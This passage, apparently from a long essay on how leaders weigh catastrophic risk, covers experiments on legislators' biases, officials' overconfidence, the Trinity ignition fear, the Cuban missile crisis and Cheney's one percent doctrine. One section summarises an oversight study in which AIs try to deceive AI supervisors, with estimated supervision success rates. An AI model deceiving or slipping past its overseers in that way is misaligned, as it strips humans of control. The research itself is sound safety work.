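| Chose the gamble when the options described lives lost | 80% | 71% |
| Voted for more money for a disappointing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Chose whichever economic plan was the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

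The first two rows are the clearest evidence that politicians make the same errors as other people. Changing the wording shifted legislators' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' choices by 35. Many legislators had evidently not weighed this gamble, judging by the rewording test.

Legislators also seemed more likely to choose the gamble overall, but this is less certain. When Sheffer and colleagues compared them with citizens of similar age and the same sex, the raw shares choosing the gamble were nearly equal in Belgium (56% of legislators and 57% of citizens) and Canada (57% and 55%). The gap was sizeable only in Israel (59% and 48%), but just 29 Israeli legislators took the test.

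The loan question was meant to detect the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of the money or effort already put into it. In the scenario, a government had lent $500 million to small businesses and recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The department running the program now wanted another $100 million, and projected that it would recover this and the entire shortfall within a year. Legislators were more supportive of the extension, which Sheffer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were more prone to the fallacy.

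That reading is doubtful, because a legislator who believed the projection would be spending $100 million to get back at least $150 million, an excellent investment regardless of the earlier loss. The size of that loss also made little difference, since 86% of legislators voted for the extension after the small loss and 81% after the large one. Perhaps legislators trust government departments more than citizens do. Ideology explains only some of the support, because even legislators who were sceptical of government intervention voted for the extension 81% of the time.

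Trust of this kind could still be dangerous. Most legislators accepted the department's next projection even though its previous one had been wrong. Sheffer and Loewen suggest in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that sunk costs help explain why governments escalate wars that have already killed many people. Believing the latest promise of victory would also lead governments to escalate.

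To test for status quo bias, Sheffer and colleagues described two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit, and varied which was presented as current policy. Among legislators, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo, and 34% chose it when the other plan was. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and 40%. Presenting a plan as current policy therefore strongly influenced both groups, and perhaps legislators slightly more.

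The question about waiting offers some support for the other side of the debate. Legislators and citizens were about equally patient on average, but those averages leave out people whose answers contradicted each other, such as by accepting a two-year wait for $12 million and refusing it for $14 million. About 30% of legislators gave inconsistent answers, compared with half of the citizens. This may be because legislators are better at such problems, or because an interviewer was in the room with them while the citizens filled in an online form.

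To test the effect of political pressure, Sheffer and colleagues also had some legislators read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote on the loan programme. Support was 81% with this added pressure and 86% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The thought of having to answer to voters therefore didn't reliably make legislators more careful. But imagined pressure may not affect legislators the way real pressure does, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly elections affect actual decisions.

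### Smaller errors in other parliaments

Experiments suggest that politicians depart from expected utility in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, found this pattern when they gave Dutch members of parliament some choices with real payments and some hypothetical political dilemmas. Vis and Stolwijk add that the MPs were less inclined than other people to overweight very small probabilities.

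A leader who judges small probabilities more accurately would not necessarily make safer decisions, because a politician who treats a 5% risk as 5% has less reason to fund protection against it than one who overweights it.

Linde and Vis also found that votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting the MPs' reference point, the point from which people measure gains and losses. People usually take more risks when they see themselves as losing. A minister whose policies are working but whose party is falling in the polls might therefore gamble, even though the country doesn't need to take the risk. It is unclear whether politicians do this with dangers to public safety. If they do, something other than the size of the danger decides whether they take the risk.

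In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) put political problems to elected politicians and concluded that framing effects "do not disappear with expertise". Their 2004 working paper, *How Politicians Make Decisions*, stressed that expertise may weaken such effects, which is consistent with the later conclusion. An undated version of the 2007 paper says that the politicians violated expected utility theory but appeared more rational than students. The politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less reckless about losses.

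Vis and Stolwijk compared students with elected councillors from 27 of the larger Dutch municipalities. In one problem, participants read a description of a woman that suggested she was a feminist. They then judged how likely it was that she worked in a bank, and how likely it was that she worked in a bank and was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank employee is a bank employee. Both groups tended to get this wrong, students slightly more often, though the difference was only marginally significant.

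This error could matter for rare disasters. A committee may think a detailed scenario, in which a terrorist group steals a particular virus from a particular laboratory, is more likely than "a serious laboratory leak", even though the theft is only one of many ways a leak could happen. The committee might then guard against that theft and neglect other causes of a leak.

### Politicians like risk more

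Leaders could judge the odds perfectly and still take more risks than other people if they enjoy risk more or fear it less. In *Are political representatives more risk-loving than the electorate?*, Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2018) report on a questionnaire they sent in 2012 to every member of the German federal parliament and four state parliaments. They compared the replies from 175 federal and 123 state legislators with those of some 18,000 people in a long-running national survey that used the same questions.

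In *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (2013), Heß and colleagues found that federal legislators rated their general willingness to take risks at an average of 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The public's average that year was 4.8. Legislators also reported more willingness to take risks in driving, money, sport, health, careers and trusting other people. The difference remained when the researchers matched each legislator with citizens of the same sex and education and almost the same age. Legislators even rated themselves as more risk-loving than the self-employed did.

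Politicians may overstate their willingness to take risks because they like to sound bold, so the questionnaire also asked people to imagine that they had won a lottery and could invest part of the prize, with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing half of it. Politicians again tended to take the riskier option. An investment of €100 would become €125 on average, so the more cautious citizens gave up expected gains.

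About a quarter of the legislators replied, and the bolder ones may have been more willing to answer. Some may also have had an assistant fill in the form, although the covering letter asked them not to. Still, a gap of 1.6 points is large, and one would expect politicians to be more tolerant of risk, because a political career takes years of effort and can end in a single election, which probably deters cautious people. Unelected officials may share this taste for risk. *Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017), which surveyed 106 officials in German ministries, describes both politicians and bureaucrats as risk-loving.

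Small differences in risk aversion can greatly change how much extinction risk a person would accept. In Jones's first model, lowering the coefficient of relative risk aversion from 2 to 1 raised the acceptable risk from about 4% to about 33%. The German survey doesn't measure that coefficient, and its answers about driving and sport don't show how much extinction risk a respondent would accept. But a leader who is unusually willing to take risks might choose a gamble that most voters would refuse, even after calculating correctly and without any perverse incentive.

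Heß and colleagues suggest that this could be a useful division of labour because, in exceptional situations, bold politicians can take risks that their constituents would avoid. Their examples include F. W. de Klerk's decision to end apartheid. The argument works best for decisions that a country can reverse, or at least survive, and is much less reassuring when voters would also suffer the catastrophe if the risk went wrong.

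A more recent German finding could easily give the opposite impression, but it concerns fairness between people. University of Mannheim's *How Politicians Really Decide* (2026) reports that legislators often care more about preventing the worst outcome than about maximising expected benefits. In the underlying experiment, by Ambuehl and co-authors, legislators facing conflicts between people tended to spare one person their least-favoured option even if this denied others their favourite. Most of the public shared this view of fairness. The experiment doesn't show how legislators would treat a small chance of disaster for everybody.

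### When most treatments change nothing

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tried to settle the wider dispute in 2022 by collecting experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. He checked whether each treatment, such as a change of wording, affected the two groups differently. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked the result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Of 162 paired treatments, 39 had significantly different effects. With that many comparisons, about eight would look significant by chance, and correcting for this reduced the number to 19, or 12%.

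Kertzer concluded that elites and the public usually respond alike. Guntermann and Lenz accept the arithmetic but point out a problem with the inference. If a change of wording affects nobody, politicians and citizens will respond alike whether or not they think alike. After excluding 23 treatments that were placebos, weren't political or were otherwise unsuitable, they found that only 28 of the remaining 139 had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites.

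Of the 28 treatments that affected the public, 12 (43%) had a significantly different effect on elites. Of the 30 that affected elites, 19 (63%) had a different effect on the public. These figures probably exaggerate the gap. A treatment is more likely to reach significance in one group if chance has inflated its effect there, and that inflation also makes the two groups look more different. With so few cases, the true share could be as low as Kertzer's 12% or a good deal higher.

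After Guntermann and Lenz merged similar treatments, 90 remained, and 24 of these tested well-established psychological biases. Elites differed from the public on 5 of those 24, before any correction for chance results, and on 27 of the other 66. So the claim that leaders make the same errors as everyone else is best supported for the well-established biases, including framing. Leaders seem more likely to differ from the public on other political questions, where their knowledge and interests are different.

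Even this comparison is limited, because small experiments often miss real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for. Experiments on politicians probably have no better chance, because their samples are small.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the public. The two groups' opinions were much closer once he adjusted for the fact that elites are older, better educated and more often male. Guntermann and Lenz confirmed the similarity by comparing elites and members of the public who had received no treatment in the experiments. The two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.87 across questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. A leader's choice may therefore owe more to traits such as age and education than to being a leader.

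### How often officials are right

Framing experiments can show that people are inconsistent, but testing whether they are overconfident requires checking a large number of probability judgements against the facts. Jeffrey Friedman did this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), using 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials, by far the largest public collection of its kind.

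The officials were taking courses at NATO's defence college, the US National War College, a Canadian military school and a Norwegian one. They came from more than 40 countries. Many were colonels or held a similar rank, and others were civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and in most classes over 90% of students took part, so the results don't depend on a few willing volunteers.

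Each official read 30 to 40 statements and gave the chance that each was true. One asked whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A well-calibrated official would be right about 90% of the statements they rated at 90%. The actual results were these:

| The official's judgement | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely to be true | 57% |
| 10% likely to be true | 32% |
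| "Almost certain" (in a version with words instead of numbers) | 68% |
| "Remote chance" (in the same version) | 12% |

When officials said they were certain, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, as were men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and foreigners.

Friedman measured each official's accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. With 57% of such statements true, the average is

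0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, where lower is better, and picking numbers at random would have scored about 0.335. The officials' 90% judgements scored worse than random numbers. Over all questions, the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than if they had always answered "50%".

They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out its benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about everything.

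Experience in national security doesn't seem to have helped. Friedman gave one National War College survey to 775 members of the public recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did considerably better, and events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. But they answered different questions and could take their time, so their results don't show that they had better judgment than the officials.

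Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than false.

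A bias of ten percentage points is enough to change a decision about safety. Suppose officials, on average, put the chance that a new laboratory is safe at 85%. If the same bias applied, officials asked for the chance that it is *unsafe* would answer about 25% on average, rather than 15%. Whoever writes the question can therefore influence the answer without lying. Friedman gives an example from 2002, when American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons and concluded that its imported aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman recommends asking officials to divide their confidence among several explanations, so that they have to consider more than one.

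The same overconfidence can lead to recklessness or to panic. An official who is 90% sure that a dangerous programme is under control, or that an enemy is about to attack, is probably too sure. In decisions about a race, the two errors could reinforce each other, since a government might be too confident both that its rival is racing and that its own precautions will work.

Friedman also tested a brief way to reduce overconfidence. Some officials, chosen at random, began the survey by spending an average of two minutes reading that earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly all of their members would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read it, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution.

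That is a large improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered "50%" to every question. They took the survey right after the training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week. The training taught them to lower their confidence, which is useful but much easier than learning which claims to be confident about.

### Rarer dangers and collective decisions

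None of these experiments examined a one-in-a-thousand danger, and judgements at that level are very hard to check. If an official correctly rated 40 separate events at one in a thousand, there would be only a 4% chance that any of them happened. If each of Friedman's 1,894 officials rated one such event, one would expect about two to occur, far too few to distinguish good judgement from bad.

Friedman's advice also doesn't work for very rare events. He tells officials to treat the chance of something they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits survey questions, which are written to be difficult. An official who applied the same rule to a well-tested dam would greatly overestimate the chance of failure and order needless evacuations. For very unlikely dangers, it makes more sense to follow Ord and colleagues and ask how likely the safety analysis is to be wrong, and what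 the risk would be if it is.

The stakes were also low. Hardly any of these leaders stood to lose anything by choosing badly, apart from the executives with $80 to lose and the Dutch MPs who made some choices for money. People may think harder when lives depend on the answer, but they may also be tired, frightened and short of time. According to Friedman, even with the high stakes of invading Iraq, senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and relied on an intuition that the country would be easy to stabilise.

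Real leaders rarely decide alone, which may be the most important difference between answering a survey and governing. Friedman describes three earlier studies of what intelligence analysts wrote in the course of their work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East and found them underconfident, meaning that the analysts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Nicholas Miller checked 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that they were very overconfident at first but improved over the years. The third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

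These analysts had time, colleagues and a professional reputation to protect, and their work suggests that an organisation can correct its members' overconfidence. But it can also overcorrect. An analyst who has good evidence for a 90% chance of disaster but writes "60%" to be safe makes it easier for a minister to do nothing.

Groups don't reliably judge risk better than their members do, either. Friedman cites experiments by Kertzer and others in which individual biases survived group discussion, and warns that people who already agree can talk each other into more extreme views. Heß and colleagues cite one study in which groups took more risk than their members' attitudes would suggest, and another in which groups came closer than individuals to the rational choice. Advisers will probably help a leader most when they disagree with each other and the leader wants to hear the disagreement.

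## How governments have weighed catastrophe against strategic advantage

In 1942, about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on the theory of the atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere, which would kill everyone on Earth. Their superiors were at war with Nazi Germany and believed it was building its own bomb. Few historical cases set catastrophe against strategic advantage so directly, but the surviving accounts disagree about how large the risk seemed and whether anyone set a limit on how much risk was acceptable.

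### Could the bomb burn the atmosphere?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made enough other nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. But very hot air also radiates energy, and the reaction dies out if the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. According to *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, they found that even at the most dangerous temperature, the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen fuses less than half as readily as they assumed,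 which would at least double that ratio.

The margin was as low as 1.6 only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could have reached. To start the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees. By the post's estimate, the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million. The report still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

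In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine interview with Arthur Compton, who had been J. Robert Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than the now famous "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly less.

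Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said this was wrong. In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In a 1991 interview, which Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had checked Teller's idea in 1942, found it incredibly unlikely, and quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. But Oppenheimer had already told Compton about the fear, and Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the idea went on "spooking in his mind".

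Buck is a weak source. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Later writers have also garbled the limit. Horgan and a 2025 Guardian story, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*, both give it as one in three million. A technical paper from the same year gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher.

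Bethe's account is more believable, but his certainty seems to have grown over the years. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, wrote that when the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

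Most likely, the physicists who did the calculations considered the danger of igniting the atmosphere negligible well before the test, and nobody gave the decision-makers a probability. Few people were involved. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that the scientists raised the danger with civilian leaders. Adolf Hitler did hear of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might become a glowing star, but Germany gave up on the bomb for practical reasons.

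If Compton did set the limit at three in a million, that risk equated to about 6,900 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. More people than that were dying in the war on an average day, so a planner who counted only people then alive would have accepted the risk to end the war a day sooner. But Compton told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, a far stricter standard that, taken literally, rules out any chance above zero.

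The bomb's expected benefit also shrank during the project. The Nation (2025) describes the alarm among the project's Chicago scientists when they realised that Germany had hardly been racing them. By April 1945 the threat that had justified the bomb had almost vanished. Anyone weighing the risk of ignition against that threat should have reconsidered then. There is no sign that anyone did, though they would have had no reason to if they already thought ignition impossible.

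### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Bethe's claim that ignition was "simply impossible" is true only if the physics and the arithmetic are right, so Ord and colleagues' allowance for flawed arguments applies here too. If the chance of a serious error at Los Alamos was one in a thousand, the total risk would stay below three in a million only if the chance of ignition given an error was less than 0.3%.

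It may well have been. Only a fundamental error that nobody had thought of could have closed a gap of 100 million. But bomb designers did overlook important things. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, Los Alamos physicists predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. An error that size would have wiped out the margin of 1.6, though not the shortfall in temperature.

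Physicists faced the same problem before they opened the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York. One worry was that collisions might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If the yearly risk of disaster given a wrong argument were one in a thousand, the overall yearly risk would be about three in a million, some 1,500 times the published upper bound.

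*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of disaster had to be under 1.5 in ten million to stay within that limit. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was.

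One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also recommend combining independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider's physicists similarly argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, a process that could destroy Earth would already have destroyed old, dense stars that still exist. Arguments from the same small community probably share some mistakes, so the true gain is smaller.

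### A Compton constant for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT revived Compton's limit in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves, and want researchers to estimate it before anyone builds such an AI.

Researchers began with four simple games in which one AI tries to get something past another AI that supervises it. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised AI were 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, a player with that lead scores about ten of every eleven points. With the best number of intermediate supervisors, the estimated success rate ranged from 9.4% in a war game to 51.7% in a debate, where choosing a side at random would succeed 50% of the time.

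These figures aren't estimates of the real danger, because the games were simple and the AIs deceived only because the researchers told them to. Tegmark puts the threat from such an AI at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wants companies to publish their own figures, and says it isn't enough to say "we feel good about it".

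A single number would also leave out how often people take the risk. If p is the chance of losing control each time and this happens once every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With one such risk a year, it takes this long for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half:

| Chance of losing control each time | Years until control is no better than even |
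|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 231,000 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 |

The calculation would be harder for AI than it was in 1945. Konopinski and his colleagues knew which quantities mattered, so they could exaggerate every uncertain one and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody knows which quantities matter for AI. Asking companies to estimate the risk might still be worthwhile if it made them publish their reasoning, which outsiders could then criticize.

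People also cite the Trinity test to predict recklessness. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a 2026 open letter that the Manhattan Project had feared igniting the atmosphere and run the test anyway, and that rivalry with China might lead to similar risks with AI. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment* objects that the physicists had settled the question before the test. If Bethe's memory is right, Trinity is a better precedent for checking a risk before acting than for gambling on it.

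### Kennedy's odds

The Cuban missile crisis was a much larger gamble. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed the Soviet Union installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

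Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, wrote in *Kennedy* (1965) that after the Cuban missile crisis the president put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The remark is secondhand, and Kennedy may not have meant nuclear war specifically. Sorensen also wasn't a neutral witness, since he admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide the deal over Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as one in 100. The crisis happened only once, so nobody can tell which estimate was closer.

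Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, and the recordings are better evidence. Most of his advisers didn't know about the microphones. He and his advisers talked at length about what Khrushchev might do next but hardly ever gave odds. On 19 October Kennedy told the military chiefs that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviets might take West Berlin, leaving him no option but to fire nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". Two days later an Air Force general told him that even the best air strike would probably destroy only 90% of the known missiles. On 27 October Kennedy argued, against most of his advisers, that the world would think it fair to trade the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and that he couldn't invade Cuba after refusing that trade.

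Kennedy was clearly comparing dangers, but a confrontation with a one-in-three chance of leading to war would make the world safer only if leaving the missiles in place was even more dangerous. He did fear a worse crisis over Berlin later, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said on the first day that the missiles were mainly a domestic political problem, not a military one. A week later Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted, and the president agreed.

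About a dozen advisers shaped the decision. Congressional leaders heard of it only a couple of hours before the public did, and some of them wanted an invasion. None of these people knew how dangerous an invasion would have been. The Soviet Union had around 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed a landing force. McNamara learned the details only in 1992. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member later said that the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer talked him out of it.

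These gaps are another example of the problem Ord and colleagues describe, but here they matter most for one option, the invasion. Unknown weapons could hardly make a one-in-two risk much worse, but they could make an invasion far more dangerous than the blockade. Supporters of the invasion thought the United States would easily win.

### Officials in nuclear war games

One crisis can't show how leaders usually behave, so researchers also use war games, in which officials play the leaders of countries in an invented conflict. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the declassified records of 26 games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none.

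Fear of retaliation can't explain that last finding. Players also doubted that the weapons would be useful and worried about their country's reputation. Their restraint counts against the idea that officials will take any risk for an advantage. But restraint is easy in a game, where no one loses a real city or election by backing down. Players don't always show it, either. Paul Bracken, who took part in a 1983 game called Proud Prophet, later wrote that it ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people. The players were following the actual American strategy of the time, which suggests that plans made beforehand can override the caution of the people who carry them out.

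### One percent as a certainty

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney then set a rule that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind relied heavily on interviews with officials, some of them unhappy with Cheney, so Cheney's exact wording is uncertain.

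The rule rests on a sensible idea, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this principle and compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city easily justified sending the CIA's director to Pakistan to ask questions.

But taking a risk seriously is different from treating it as certain. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a military response would prevent it but kill 5,000. If the attack is certain, the response saves a net 95,000 lives. If the chance is 1%, the response prevents 1,000 expected deaths and causes 5,000. The response saves more lives than it takes only if the chance of an attack is above 5%, but officials who follow the doctrine disregard that chance. Ordinary probability weighting is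 a milder distortion. Under the formula from prospect theory, with the γ of 0.7 used earlier, a 1% chance affects a decision about as much as a 4% chance should.

The doctrine also doesn't help officials choose when both options are dangerous. If an invasion had a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear attack and a 1% chance of provoking one, they couldn't treat both as certain and would have to choose which danger to count. The same administration had cited incomplete scientific knowledge when it rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, so it didn't apply Cheney's standard to every catastrophe.

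The link that Suskind and others draw between the doctrine and the invasion of Iraq is less convincing. In August 2002 Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Someone who believes that doesn't need a special rule for small probabilities. Overconfidence explains the decision at least as well, though a rule that makes the probability irrelevant also removes a reason to check it.

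### How agencies handle uncertain catastrophes

An executive order and a White House document, Circular A-4, require American agencies that write safety rules to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, including their probabilities. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found that agencies often leave out catastrophes. No public analysis of a regulation had tried to value reducing the risk of pandemics, bioterrorism or uncontrolled AI, and some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the cost of carbon ignored extreme warming. The requirements also apply only to formal rules, so they don't cover decisions such as whether to fund research on dangerous viruses.

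Extreme outcomes can dominate an estimate even when scientists agree about the ordinary ones. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists have estimated a 90% chance that this would cause two to five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5% chance of more. An analyst who assumes the probabilities follow a bell curve leaves out most of the risk of catastrophe, because warming beyond six degrees is then very unlikely. If the probabilities have a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%.

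Some economists and lawyers would drop the numbers and guard against the worst case. Phillips-Robins disagrees, because every option has a terrible worst case. A heart drug might save thousands of lives but have a 0.001% chance of a hidden defect that would harm ten million people. The expected number harmed is 100, yet a worst-case rule would ban the drug. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to do the calculation and explain in words why the policy makes sense, especially when the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

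This seems wise, given how much such results depend on the estimated risk. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. If the Brookhaven collider's risk was two in a billion, its expected cost was $1.2 million a year, which a regulator could ignore. If the risk was three in a million, the estimate after allowing for error, the expected cost was $1.8 billion a year, more than the collider cost to build.

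Courts sometimes let agencies treat such risks as zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assume, when licensing power plants, that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Court reasoned that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis, and was using the figure for a limited purpose. It added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

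In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the Court's leading opinion required the workplace safety agency to find a "significant" risk before regulating. Its example of a risk too small to count was a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water. Ignoring odds that small is reasonable when the danger is to one drinker, but not when it is to everyone alive. Judges' deference to experts is also riskiest at the frontiers of science, where hidden errors are most likely and judges are least able to spot them.

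### What the decisions suggest about motives

These cases give only limited support to the view that leaders take such gambles because they judge the benefits to be worth the risk. Compton's supposed limit was a fixed number that did not depend on the benefit, and Cheney's rule ignored the probability. Kennedy came closest to weighing risk against benefit, and his choices changed as he learned more about the options. Even so, nobody seems to have asked how much risk of nuclear war was worth taking to remove the missiles.

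Incentives explain more of these decisions. Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, though it can't explain why the work continued after Germany collapsed. During the Cuban missile crisis, both doing nothing and being seen to make a deal would have hurt Kennedy politically at home. He made a deal but kept it secret, as one would expect of a leader who preferred the safer option and feared being punished for it. Cheney's rule may also reflect incentives, because voters blame officials for failing to stop an attack but seldom for taking precautions against one that was never coming.

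In hindsight, American officials misjudged the forces in Cuba and the weapons in Iraq, and the physicists misjudged the size of Castle Bravo. But most of these errors came from a lack of knowledge, and even people who handle probabilities perfectly could have made them. The one percent doctrine is a clearer case of misjudgement, since it turned probability neglect into a policy.

All of this evidence comes from a world that survived. Suppose there had been ten crises like the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of getting through all ten without nuclear war would be 90% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and 35% if each had a 10% chance. Ten peaceful endings would therefore favour the lower figure by about 2.6 to one, provided that historians would have survived a war to record it. If a war would have killed everyone, every historian would look back on ten peaceful endings whichever figure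 was true.

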